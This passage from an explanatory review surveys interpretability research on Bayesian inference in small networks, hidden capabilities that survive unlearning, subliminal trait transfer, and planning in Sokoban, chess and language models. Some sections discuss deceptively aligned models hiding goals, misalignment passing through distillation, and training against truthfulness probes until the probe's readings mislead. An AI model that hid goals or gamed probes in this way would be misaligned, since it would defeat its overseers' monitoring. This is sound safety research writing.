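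Another transformer, trained without attention in its top two layers, had an error of only 0.0016 bits at the training length, but 0.56 bits at 30 observations and 1.79 at 50. So a network could match the posterior very closely at the training length without having learned an update that works on longer sequences.

Agarwal and colleagues describe the pairing network as eliminating hypotheses layer by layer. Removing any one layer raised its error more than tenfold, and one attention head in the first layer mattered far more than the others. In deeper layers, attention concentrated increasingly on options that were still possible. As with the value neurons that Xu and colleagues removed, the rise in error shows that the network relies on these parts but doesn't show what they represent. The exact answer in this task depends only on which outputs have already appeared. A network that marked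 those outputs and spread its probability evenly over the rest would match the posterior without representing any of the 2.4 × 10^18 rules.

### Similar predictions from different architectures

Agarwal and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, Mamba and plain feed-forward networks. LSTMs, the type of recurrent network that Mikulik and colleagues used, carry a state from step to step, as does Mamba, a newer design. A plain feed-forward network receives the whole sequence at once and has neither attention nor a running state. In a third task, which tested recall, the network read 16 cue-and-target pairs and then had to give the target for one of the cues.

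| Architecture | Pairing task, entropy error | Hidden Markov models, entropy error | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 bits | 0.049 bits | 100% |
| Mamba | 0.010 bits | 0.024 bits | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 bits | 0.411 bits | 0.5% |
| Plain feed-forward | 1.85 bits | 0.40 bits | at chance |

The proposed explanation is that the tasks require different operations. For the pairing task, a network only has to add to a fixed checklist of used outputs. For the hidden Markov models, it must also carry its probability estimates forward according to the changing rules of the hidden system. For recall, it must find an earlier item by its content. LSTMs managed only the pairing task. Their success in Mikulik and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this explanation, since an optimal predictor of coin tosses needs only running counts.

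The exact ranking is less certain. On the hidden Markov models, the transformer in this comparison had an error of 0.049 bits, about 650 times that of the nearly same-sized transformer described above, which Agarwal and colleagues had optimized for the task. Mamba's advantage over the transformer may therefore depend on training choices. The researchers caution that the results show what each architecture achieved under standard training, not the best it could achieve.

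Mamba has no attention, so it can't have used the transformer's method. Its final activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, but a linear probe could only partly recover the posterior's entropy from them (an R² of 0.40). Agarwal and colleagues call its mechanism "qualitatively different" from the transformer's. The two trained networks are a real example of different computations approaching the same posterior.

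### Inferring what kind of rule applies

In those tasks, there was no uncertainty about the kind of rule. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) adds that uncertainty. In its main task, half of the sequences follow an arbitrary one-to-one rule on 16 symbols. The other half follow a rule that swaps symbols in pairs, so that if 3 leads to 9, then 9 leads to 3.

Suppose the first two observations map 3 to 9 and 5 to 12. They raise the posterior probability of swapping only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.55. If the third observation maps 9 to 3, the probability rises to 0.95, because an arbitrary rule would produce that result only one time in 14. A transformer with 2.8 million weights tracked these probabilities with an average error of 0.004, and its entropy error was 0.011 bits. It did equally well when the researchers gave the symbols new random names in every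 sequence.

Rotations gave a different result. A rotation adds the same number to every input, wrapping round from 15 to 0. With fixed symbols, the transformer learned to distinguish rotations from arbitrary rules, with an error of 0.12 bits. When every sequence used new names and began with a key to them, the error was 1.28 bits. Increasing the network to 316 million weights reduced the error only to 1.17 bits. When the researchers kept the same unfamiliar names throughout training, the error fell to 0.009 bits.

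The network could evidently learn the arithmetic, and in a separate test a transformer learned to read the key perfectly. But training did not connect the two steps. A transformer that had to read the key and then add a number was right only 18.6% of the time, compared with 6.25% for guessing.

Even with fixed symbols, training failed on rules that multiply the input by one number and then add another. The error was 1.11 bits with 2.8 million weights and 1.12 bits with 25 million. Dalal and colleagues did not try the longer training and gradual introduction that had helped with rotations, so they leave open whether such rules are unlearnable.

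In every version, the exact posterior was the optimum of the training objective. Renaming the symbols changes only the labels in Bayes' rule, so it would not have affected a system that applied the rule to the underlying hypotheses. These failures are more informative about the mechanism than the successes because they show that the learned procedure depended on whether the network could easily compute the relevant relation from the tokens. For the swapping task, Dalal and colleagues suggest that an attention head finds the earlier appearance of the current symbol and retrieves its partner, but they did not look inside the network to check.

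### Regression by internal optimization

A network can also reach a Bayesian posterior by running an optimization process internally. The clearest example is linear regression from examples in the prompt. Suppose a hidden weight w comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Each example consists of an input x and an output `y = w*x + noise`, and the noise has variance s2. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability density of w is proportional to

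```
exp(-w^2 / 2) * exp(-[sum of (y_i - w*x_i)^2] / (2*s2))
```

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by -2 × s2 shows that the most probable w is the one that minimizes

```
[sum of (y_i - w*x_i)^2] + s2 * w^2
```

The posterior is a normal distribution, so its mean is also its peak, which minimizes squared error plus a penalty on large weights. KL-regularized training also links a penalized objective to a posterior, but its solution is a distribution over texts rather than a single number.

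If the noise variance is 0.25 and the two examples are an input of 1 with output 2 and an input of 2 with output 3, the posterior mean is 8 / 5.25, or 1.524. A network could compute two sums and divide to get this value. It could also start with w at 0 and repeatedly adjust w to reduce the penalized error. With a step size of 0.1 on half that error, gradient descent gives 0.8, then 1.18, then 1.36, and after ten steps it is within 0.001 of the posterior mean.

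Attention is well suited to such steps. Starting from zero, one step of size eta moves w to eta times the sum of `x_i * y_i`. The prediction for a new input x is then

```
eta * sum of y_i * (x_i * x)
```

To compute this sum, the network compares the new input with each earlier input and adds up the earlier outputs, weighted by how closely the inputs match. Linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the usual normalization, does this. According to Dalal and colleagues, von Oswald and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023) that linear attention layers implement one step of gradient descent on squared error, and that transformers can acquire learning algorithms that run as they process a prompt. Further layers can carry out further steps of gradient descent.

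A network that worked this way would match the posterior mean and would also be a mesa-optimizer in a narrow sense, so a Bayesian output doesn't rule out internal optimization. But the network would be optimizing its fit to the examples in the prompt, which is very different from having goal-directed circuitry or doing the kind of planning that researchers have looked for in game-playing networks.

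Optimizing w gives only the mean of the posterior prediction. In the example, the prediction for an input of 3 has a mean of 4.57 and a variance of 0.68, of which 0.25 comes from noise and the rest from uncertainty about w. A network that matched the whole distribution would have to compute the variance too.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the whole distribution, using three hidden weights and six examples. A four-layer transformer came within 0.034 nats of the exact prediction, and a plain feed-forward network came within 0.22. They studied internal mechanisms on other tasks, so this result doesn't show whether the transformer optimized in steps or used a more direct calculation. An investigator could look for estimates that improve from layer to layer, as 0.8, 1.18 and 1.36 do in the example, then alter one and see whether the later ones change accordingly.

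### Doubts about large pretrained models

The gradient-descent result shows that a transformer can run an optimizer internally, but not that pretraining on text produces one. It is weak evidence about large language models, which learn mainly from ordinary text and generally use more complicated forms of attention. Agarwal and colleagues call it an open question whether the structures they found in small networks arise in large pretrained ones.

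Dalal and colleagues tested five commercial language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the swapping task. The models generally became more certain as evidence accumulated, and their estimates moved in the right direction. But their entropy errors ranged from 0.55 to 1.07 bits, far above the 0.011 bits of the small transformer trained for the task. These measurements were rough because the researchers had only the five most probable tokens for some models and 20 sampled answers for others.

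The prompts also omitted that half of the rules in the test were swaps, which the exact posterior used for comparison assumed. They did specify that the rule was one-to-one. A perfectly Bayesian model with a low prior on swaps would also have scored badly, so we can't tell from the errors whether a model doesn't reason in a Bayesian way or starts with a different prior.

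## Can networks with the same outputs differ inside in ways that matter later?

Two networks that give the same outputs in tests can differ inside in ways that matter later, because developers keep training their models, users send prompts that no test covered, and some safety methods read a model's activations directly. Experiments with small networks show this, at least when one network has learned a skill that it no longer displays. The difference would have no practical effect if the networks agreed on every input and nobody trained them further or looked inside them.

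### A skill that the outputs no longer show

The clearest evidence comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove a capability from a trained model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model to imitate one that never had the capability is enough to remove it. In each of two settings, they trained a skilled model on two kinds of material and an "oracle" model with the same architecture on only one of them.

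| | Language | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each model | 100 million weights | 300 million weights |
| Material for both models | English web text | Addition, subtraction and English text |
| Material for the skilled model only | Korean web text | Multiplication and division |
| Initial training | 2 billion tokens for the skilled model, 1 billion for the oracle | 1,000 steps for each model |
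| Later training on the missing skill | About 8 million tokens | About 2 million tokens, including English text |
| Measure of the skill | Prediction loss on unseen Korean text | Accuracy on unseen problems |

Lee and colleagues then trained two students to copy the oracle's next-token probabilities. The converted student started with the skilled model's weights, and the fresh student with random weights. The training loss was the KL divergence between the oracle's probabilities and the student's, averaged over text that included the missing skill. On Korean text, the converted student had to reproduce the poor predictions of an oracle that had never learned Korean. In both settings, the loss approached zero for both students.

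Finally, Lee and colleagues trained the oracle and both students on the missing skill for 500 steps. They measured progress every five steps and repeated the test at ten learning rates, which control how far each step moves the weights. The converted student's loss on Korean fell much faster than the oracle's, and so did its error on multiplication and division. The fresh student's curves stayed close to the oracle's. The converted student learned faster at every learning rate, and also when each model was compared at its own best rate. The Korean text in this test was less than 1% of the text the skilled model was originally trained on.

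Suppose part of a network computes the product of two numbers and passes it to the output through a single weight. If training sets that weight to zero, the network gives the same outputs as one that can't multiply. Further training can restore the skill by raising that one weight, whereas a network without the calculation must learn it from scratch. *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, a personal account by one of the paper's coauthors, gives a similar explanation, that the easiest path for training is to reconnect the outputs to structure that is still there. This is a plausible reading of the relearning curves, but they measure the speed of relearning and don't identify the circuits responsible.

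The fresh student processed the same Korean text while copying the oracle, so exposure to Korean characters doesn't explain the converted student's advantage. The total amount of training is harder to rule out, because the converted student had also gone through the skilled model's training and so had trained for longer. The comparison would have been cleaner with another student that had trained for just as long without the missing skill.

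Lee and colleagues also varied how much of the old weights survived. They began by suppressing a skill with a standard unlearning method. In the arithmetic setting, ten training steps cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 86.75% to 1.25%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 87.5% to 79.5%. They then damaged a copy of the suppressed model by changing each weight according to

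```
new weight = (1 - a) * old weight + a * b * random noise
```

where `a` sets the amount of damage and `b` the size of the noise. They trained the damaged copy to reproduce the suppressed model's outputs, then tested how fast it relearned the skill. Relearning slowed as `a` rose. For Korean, the effect was noticeable at 0.2, while arithmetic needed values of about 0.55 or more. This supports the view that the inherited weights carry the skill. The outputs matched less closely than in the oracle experiment, though, because training could stop once the copy had regained 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the skill it was meant to keep.

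The evidence is weaker for larger models. Lee and colleagues applied the damaging method to a model with about 2 billion weights, aiming to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The model relearned that knowledge more slowly, but the method was not clearly better than others at removing it while keeping general ability. They could use only mild damage. At `a` = 0.6, the retrained model scored 25% on a general knowledge test, compared with 55% for the undamaged model. They suspect they had too little retraining data, just 0.015% of the original training text.

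### Whether a goal could survive in the same way

Lee and colleagues conclude that training can change a model's outputs drastically while leaving its underlying capabilities intact. This may not extend to goals, because neither predicting Korean nor doing division requires goal-directed circuitry. The converted student's skill at Korean also stayed hidden at first, and it predicted Korean about as badly as the oracle until the researchers trained it on Korean.

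*Bitter Lessons* extends the result to a deceptively aligned model, one that behaves well while hiding unsafe aims or structure. It suggests that training a fresh network on that model's outputs might give developers a better chance of a model that is safe throughout, because the student "learns what the teacher is pretending to be", though the author calls this explanation speculative. In an online discussion of the paper *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, one contributor was unsure whether copying would reliably transfer scheming or a misaligned goal, and worried that misalignment could emerge in any later training.

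A network might retain a goal through training, because a loss based on outputs can't penalize circuitry that has stopped affecting them, whether that circuitry once served a skill or a goal. But it isn't known whether a goal can stop affecting outputs and later return intact. Lee and colleagues' experiment is a good reason to test this, though we can't predict the result from it. Researchers could deliberately train a network to pursue some outcome, train it to match the outputs of a network that never pursued that outcome, and then look for the goal on new inputs or after unrelated training.

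### Different methods learned from the same data

The converted student had learned something the fresh student never had, but networks can also differ inside when they learn the same task from the same examples. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues studied small transformers that add numbers, with sums wrapping round at 59 as hours on a clock wrap round at 12.

Some of the networks used a method that Zhong and colleagues call the clock. Such a network represents each number as a position on a circle and adds two numbers by rotation. On a 12-hour clock face, adding 5 to 1 turns the hand from 1 to 6.

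Other networks used a method called the pizza, which averages the two positions. The midpoint between 1 and 5 lies towards 3 o'clock, and the midpoint between 7 and 11 lies towards 9 o'clock. Both pairs add up to 6 on a clock, and both midpoints lie on the line that joins 3 and 9, so the network can compute the sum from the line on which the midpoint falls. The method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 0 and 6 is the centre of the circle, as is the midpoint of 1 and 7, so the network can't distinguish a sum of 6 from a sum of 8. Pizza networks get around this by using several circles, on which the numbers are arranged differently.

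Small changes to a network's design or starting weights could determine which method it learned, and some networks combined several methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) disputes that these methods are distinct algorithms and describes them as versions of a single, more abstract procedure. Whether two networks have the same mechanism therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is.

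The clock and pizza networks also don't have exactly the same output probabilities. Both choose the right answer, but on each circle the pizza method gives it a lower score as the two numbers approach opposite positions. Comparing the networks' probabilities could therefore reveal a difference that their accuracy doesn't show. This makes them weaker evidence than Lee and colleagues' students, whose full next-token probabilities nearly matched.

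*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks whose outputs are nearly identical. Each network draws one picture. It takes the coordinates of a point and returns the colour at that point, so the picture shows the network's output at every position. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing which variants to keep. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures.

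The pictures looked the same, but changing single weights had very different effects. In a Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one weight could open and close the mouth, and changing another could make an eye wink. In the network trained by gradient descent, such changes tended to distort the picture without altering any one feature cleanly. Since the two networks agreed across the whole picture, testing more points would not have revealed this difference. The researchers found it only by altering the weights, which further training also does. Kumar and colleagues suggest that disorganized internals may harm large models' ability to generalize and keep learning, but results from a few tiny networks aren't enough to establish that.

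### Copying from a shared starting point

A network's starting weights also affect what it learns from another network's outputs. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers in the required format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on what remained. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

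In another experiment, the teacher was a model that gave harmful answers to ordinary questions after being fine-tuned on insecure computer code. A student trained only on that teacher's filtered number sequences also began to give some harmful answers. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models.

A network with two adjustable weights shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose its two outputs are

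```
number output = w1 + w2
animal output = w2
```

and both weights start at 0. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises `w2` to 1, which also changes its number output from 0 to 1. A student with the same starting weights trains only to match the number output. Gradient descent raises both weights equally until they add up to 1, so each reaches 0.5. The student's animal output has also risen to 0.5, although its training never involved animals. In a network with different starting weights, the weights that control the numbers may have no such connection to the animal output.

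Cloud and colleagues prove a general version for a teacher that is one small training step from the shared starting point. If the student takes a small enough step towards the teacher's outputs, on any inputs, its weights do not move away from the teacher's. *Bitter Lessons* describes this as a complementary explanation of why the fresh student in Lee and colleagues' experiment did not inherit the hidden skill.

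The owl experiment shows that good agreement on one kind of input is weak evidence about behaviour on another. An investigator who checked only the student's number sequences would have had no reason to expect a preference for owls. The experiment doesn't compare two networks with identical outputs, though, since the student's answers about animals clearly changed.

### Training against a probe

Two models that produce the same text could also differ in how reliably an investigator can read their activations. A commenter proposed such a case in the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano's 2023 defence of his early work on the technique. In this case, developers fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning, with a reward from probes that use its activations to estimate whether it is being truthful. They then train another model on its outputs until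 the two models' outputs match almost perfectly. The commenter expected the first model to score higher on the truthfulness probes, because it was trained to do so.

Suppose a probe measures truthfulness by adding two activations, only one of which affects the text. Training against the probe can raise the other activation, and so the probe's reading, without changing what the model writes. A model trained only on the text gets no signal to make that change. The two models would have the same outputs, but the probe would be misleading in one of them.

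The probe example was part of an argument about whether a fine-tuned model could be "fighting" its developers. The commenter used this word for a model whose own goals conflict with the developers' goals, not for a predictor that writes a hostile character's words. Another participant objected that both models produce actions expected to have certain effects, and said that the distinction felt "like anthropomorphizing or magical thinking". The example partly answers this objection because it describes a measurable difference between two models with the same outputs. But gradient descent could raise the probe's reading without giving the model a goal, by strengthening whatever activations earned reward.

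The commenter didn't specify the copying model's starting weights, which could affect the outcome. If both models started from the same original model, Cloud and colleagues' result suggests that copying could reproduce part of the internal change, insofar as that change affected the outputs. A copying model that started with fresh weights would be much less likely to acquire it.

Nobody appears to have run this exact comparison, but developers have begun to use probes as rewards. Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes on a model's internal representations as the reward for reducing false statements. It reports 58% fewer hallucinations in a 12-billion-weight model when run with its probing system, and that the probe still worked as a monitor after training. This counts against the idea that using a probe as a reward always ruins it as a monitor. The result bears directly on the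 thought experiment only if the probe read the activations of the model being trained. If it read those of a frozen copy, training had no direct way to raise the probe's reading without changing the text.

### What a preference-trained model inherits

Preference training starts from the original model's weights, so a fine-tuned model resembles the converted student more than the fresh one. Suppose developers reward a model for never cursing until it matches the target posterior almost perfectly. Its outputs would be nearly the same as those of a new network trained only on clean text from the posterior. But if the inherited weights still carried the ability to curse, a little training on curses would probably make the fine-tuned model curse sooner than the new network.

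The theorem doesn't distinguish these two networks, but their starting weights and training history help determine how they behave after further training or on unfamiliar inputs. Two models could give the same outputs on a million prompts, then diverge after 500 steps of the same additional training.

The inheritance of circuits from the original model gives the conditioning hypothesis some support. If a multiplication circuit can survive training that hides it, the circuitry for predicting text is even more likely to survive, because the fine-tuned model still needs it to write fluently. It is therefore plausible that much of a preference-trained model is still a predictor, though training could also have added goal-directed circuitry that uses those predictions.

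## Have search and planning been found inside trained networks?

Gradient descent can build circuits that plan. Researchers have found them in networks that play games and, in a more limited form, in language models. One small puzzle-solving network also compares alternative plans. But nobody has shown that any of these networks matches the kind of target posterior that KL-regularized training aims at, so these studies don't establish what preference training usually builds.

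There is some reason to expect a language model that matches the posterior to look ahead, because its next-token probabilities depend on soft value, a forecast about text that hasn't been written yet. But a learned heuristic can also supply that forecast without look-ahead. To tell which one a network uses, researchers have to find information about future text inside it and test how the network uses that information.

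### What would count as planning

Suppose a model is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes improvising, where the model picks each word as it comes and looks for a rhyme only at the end, from planning, where it chooses "rabbit" in advance and writes a line that leads to it. Either process could produce the same couplet, so researchers need evidence from inside the model to tell which one it used.

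| Finding | In the couplet | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read future content | A probe finds "rabbit" in the activations at the end of the first line | Whether the network uses this information |
| Future content causes the output | Suppressing "rabbit" there changes the last word of the second line | Whether the earlier words prepare for the rhyme |
| A plan shapes the steps before it | The representation of "rabbit" also leads the model to write about hunger | Whether the network considered any other ending |
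| The network compares alternatives | It represents "rabbit" and "habit", evaluates both and uses the result to choose | Whether it has a goal that outlasts the task |

A network looks ahead if its representations of future content affect its output. It plans if those representations also shape the steps that lead to that content, and it searches if it compares alternatives. A network could do all of this without a lasting goal. For example, it could search for the best rhyme in one line and have no goal in the next.

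Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, explain why a successful probe isn't enough to show planning. A probe could predict many future tokens of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but counting in twos takes no planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore require an internal representation of a later word to cause the model both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits it (backward planning).

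They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. This would satisfy the first condition. But a model can write "is" without knowing the capital, so the representation probably plays no part in choosing that word, and the second condition fails.

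### A puzzle network trained without a planner

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a recurrent network that plays the game well. It has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. The network was trained by model-free reinforcement learning, which means it learned from rewards, without a built-in model of what its actions do or a built-in planning program.

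Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this design for 250 million game steps and looked for plans in its activations. For each square of the board, a probe used the 32 activations at that location in one layer to predict which way the player would next push a box off the square, if at all. Other probes predicted the player's own movements. Both kinds did far better than probes that received only the board, which suggests that the network, rather than the probes, had computed the future moves.

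Bush and colleagues then drew the predictions as arrows on the board. The arrows tended to form routes from boxes to targets. In the examples they examined, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the network began with a direct route, then replaced it with a longer one when the direct route proved impossible. This resembles bidirectional search, a standard method that searches from both the start and the goal until the two searches meet. The resemblance is a judgement from examples, and the drawings don't show how the network extends or rejects a route.

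The network's plans also improved with extra time. When the researchers held the player still for the first five steps of a level, the network ran through its layers 15 more times, and the probes' predictions became steadily more accurate. During training, the network began to solve more levels when given extra time at about the stage when researchers could first decode its plans reliably with probes.

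To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network took the short route when they didn't intervene. They then altered its activations to represent "never" on squares along the short route and a move onto the long one. This worked in 90% to 99% of trials for the player's route, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for a box's route. Random changes of similar size worked in only 28% to 34% of trials for the player and 4% to 32% for boxes.

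This is good evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them, but weaker evidence of search, because steering the network onto a longer route doesn't show that it had compared the two routes.

### Finding the comparison

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another network of the same design, with about 1.3 million weights. The network received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, minus 0.1 for every step. Their probes predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps ahead. When they altered the planned direction of a box on hard levels, the network followed the change 49% of the time. Many failures came from changes that would have trapped a box. The success rate was 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the three alternative directions worked.

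A probe for the player's own movements predicted them reasonably well, scoring 72 out of 100, but altering those movements changed the player's action in only 7% of cases. Anyone who relied on the probe would have overestimated how much the network used that information.

The network also apparently learned in training to delay so that it could improve its plan before making a push it couldn't undo. At the start of a level, the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced the reward. Plans improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers forced the network to wait six steps before its first move, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

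In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They had failed to find a representation of each plan's value, and how much the network benefited from waiting didn't match the amount of work a standard search program needed on the same levels. They acknowledged that the network might be searching by a different method.

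In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found such a method in the same network by reading its weights instead of relying on probes. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number for every square of the board. In 59 of them, a high number generally means that a box or the player will later leave that square in a particular direction. Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference was not simply due to the number of channels erased.

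The weights between the channels build a plan in several steps. The network first marks short segments of route next to the boxes, the player and the targets. It then extends each segment one square at a time, with a bias toward continuing straight ahead. Obstacles such as walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it so that another route can replace it. Where a box could leave a square in two directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active.

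Taufeeque and colleagues tested this last step on a level with two equally good routes for a box, right and then down or down and then right. Both routes appeared in the activations at first, but the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a couple of moves. When they removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. They found the same kind of competition in four more networks trained from different random starting weights.

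This meets the definition of internal search given earlier, although the network evaluates routes crudely. Each step reduces the reward, but the strength of a route doesn't encode its length. The network usually chooses the shorter route because it connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

In their view, the network shows conclusively that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. That claim is fair in a narrow sense. The network represents targets and builds routes because they end there, even on boards it has never seen, including some much larger than those used in training. What it optimizes also differs slightly from the training reward, as the treatment of route length shows. But every level has the same goal and ends when the boxes are in place. The experiments don't show that the network has any objective that could outlast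 a level or conflict with what its developers wanted.

The two studies also show that failing to find search can be weak evidence that a network doesn't search. Mostly the same researchers examined the same small network both times. Probes and comparisons with a standard search program suggested that it did not compare plans, but a closer reading of its weights showed that it did. Search would probably be harder to find in a language model, which has thousands of times as many weights and no game board to which researchers could match its plans.

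### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess engine, normally combines a network with a search program. The network can also play alone, giving a probability to every legal move in a position in a single pass through 15 layers. The network is closer to the theorem's setting than the Sokoban networks are, because developers train it to match a known distribution. The search program plays games against itself, and the network learns to give each move a probability equal to the share of the search's visits that the move received (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*).

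Training therefore compresses the results of a large search into the network's weights, which is an example of amortized computation. A network could in principle match those results by recognizing patterns on the board, without considering future moves.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. They studied puzzles that the network solved but that were difficult for a weaker one. In each puzzle, they replaced the activations at one square with those from a slightly altered position. This had an unusually large effect on the choice of the first move when a later move in the winning line would land on that square. They also found attention heads that carry information from the square of a later move back to the square of an earlier one. A probe predicted the player's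 move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to longer sequences. Counting both players' moves, the fifth move in a sequence often had a measurable effect, and probes could detect the seventh, though with low accuracy. The results depended heavily on the kind of position. One attention head was very important when the opponent's reply landed on the square of the player's first move, for example to capture the piece, but less important in other positions. The network may therefore have a collection of partly specialized circuits rather than the single general procedure a chess program would have.

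Cruz also reports that the network considers more than one line of play. When he disrupted the squares that mattered for one winning sequence, the network often switched to another. The network may be comparing alternatives, but the switch doesn't establish this. Move probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one move raises the others even if the network never compares where they lead. The evidence for search is stronger in the Sokoban network, where researchers located the connections through which one plan suppresses another.

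Sandmann and colleagues found that look-ahead inside this network doesn't always determine its move. They fed the activations from each layer into the network's output stage to see which move it would have made. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. They also repeated the tests of Jenner and colleagues and found that the network still represented the later moves of the winning line and that those representations still affected its output.

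The later layers had shifted the choice towards safer moves. In 87% of these puzzles, the winning line involved giving up material, which is usually a bad idea. Changing the activations in one late layer to reduce the weight on safety recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Sandmann and colleagues don't describe exactly how the network implements its preference for safety, but the experiment shows that this preference contributed to the errors.

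They also gave these puzzles to the search program that had produced the training data. It put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, so a network that matched its training target there would have found the answer. Such positions had probably never come up in training, which makes this an example of the earlier point about averages and rare inputs. The network missed the target because a general tendency overrode a correct calculation, so finding a planning circuit isn't enough to predict what a network will do.

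### Planning a single word in language models

Pretraining rewards language models only for predicting text, not for reaching an outcome. They may still need to plan, because the people who wrote the text often did. A poet who has "rabbit" in mind as a rhyme chooses earlier words to suit it, and a model that anticipated the rhyme could predict those words better. This kind of planning is compatible with the conditioning hypothesis because it helps the model predict text.

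Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, all fine-tuned to follow instructions. The simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over the more common "a". All five models did well when "a" was correct. Only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a".

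The researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's computation into features, most of which are inactive on any given input. Many features correspond to a recognizable concept. Before the model wrote "a" or "an", features for "accountant" were active, and they fed into features that promoted "an". Removing the features for the planned word made the larger models worse at choosing "an". On examples that a model had got wrong, multiplying those features by five made it much better at choosing "an", even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither change had much effect when the correct answer was "a".

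Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the representation of "accountant" happens to raise the score of "an" directly. When they froze the intermediate features and changed only the planned word, the effects were much weaker, so most of the influence passes through those features. They also considered whether the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit. That is less plausible for another task, in which the model had to choose between "is" and "are" before stating how many dogs were left, and similar planning features appeared there too. The planned word therefore influences the word before it, but the model plans only a word or so ahead, and the experiment doesn't show that it compared different professions.

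### Rhymes and the limits of planning

Writing a couplet requires planning further ahead. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied the carrot couplet in Anthropic's commercial assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to Hanna and Ameisen, the study found a feature for "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote the second line. Changing such features altered both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. This is the best evidence so far that a language model can plan a whole line. However, Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) point out that such explanations apply to particular prompts, whereas an analysis of weights covers every input. Planning one word also doesn't show that the model compared complete lines, or that it had any goal beyond the end of the line.

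The Qwen-3 models planned much less. Hanna and Ameisen had each model complete 985 couplets, and the largest produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time. Typically, the model wrote most of the second line with little sign of planning. Near the end of the line, features that track the poem's structure became active and directed attention back to the end of the first line, and the model copied the sound it had to match from there.

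Hanna and Ameisen checked this by changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line. In the larger models, this produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of couplets, so those features do cause later output. The researchers then removed the last word of each second line and tested whether the model had written the remaining words to suit the new rhyme. If it had, the new rhyme should have been easier to reach from the altered line than from the original, but it was equally easy from both. The models met the condition for forward planning but showed little backward planning.

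In a small minority of couplets, the larger models had a feature for a particular word active a few tokens early, such as a "night" feature before the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened such features while one of these models wrote children's stories, it sometimes produced a whole phrase that led up to the word. They interpret this as an early form of local planning, but the effect depended on how strongly they changed the features.

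In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text a model keeps its information about the coming rhyme. They trained probes on Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In the largest model of each family, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In ordinary text, similar probes predicted a word eight tokens ahead no better than word frequencies did.

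Ma and Rui then tested which of these models use the information at the line break. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended in "fright" or "fear". While the model was completing the "fright" version, they replaced its activations at one position with those from the "fear" version and checked whether the second line rhymed with "fear". The table gives the share of completions that switched to the other rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in every layer.

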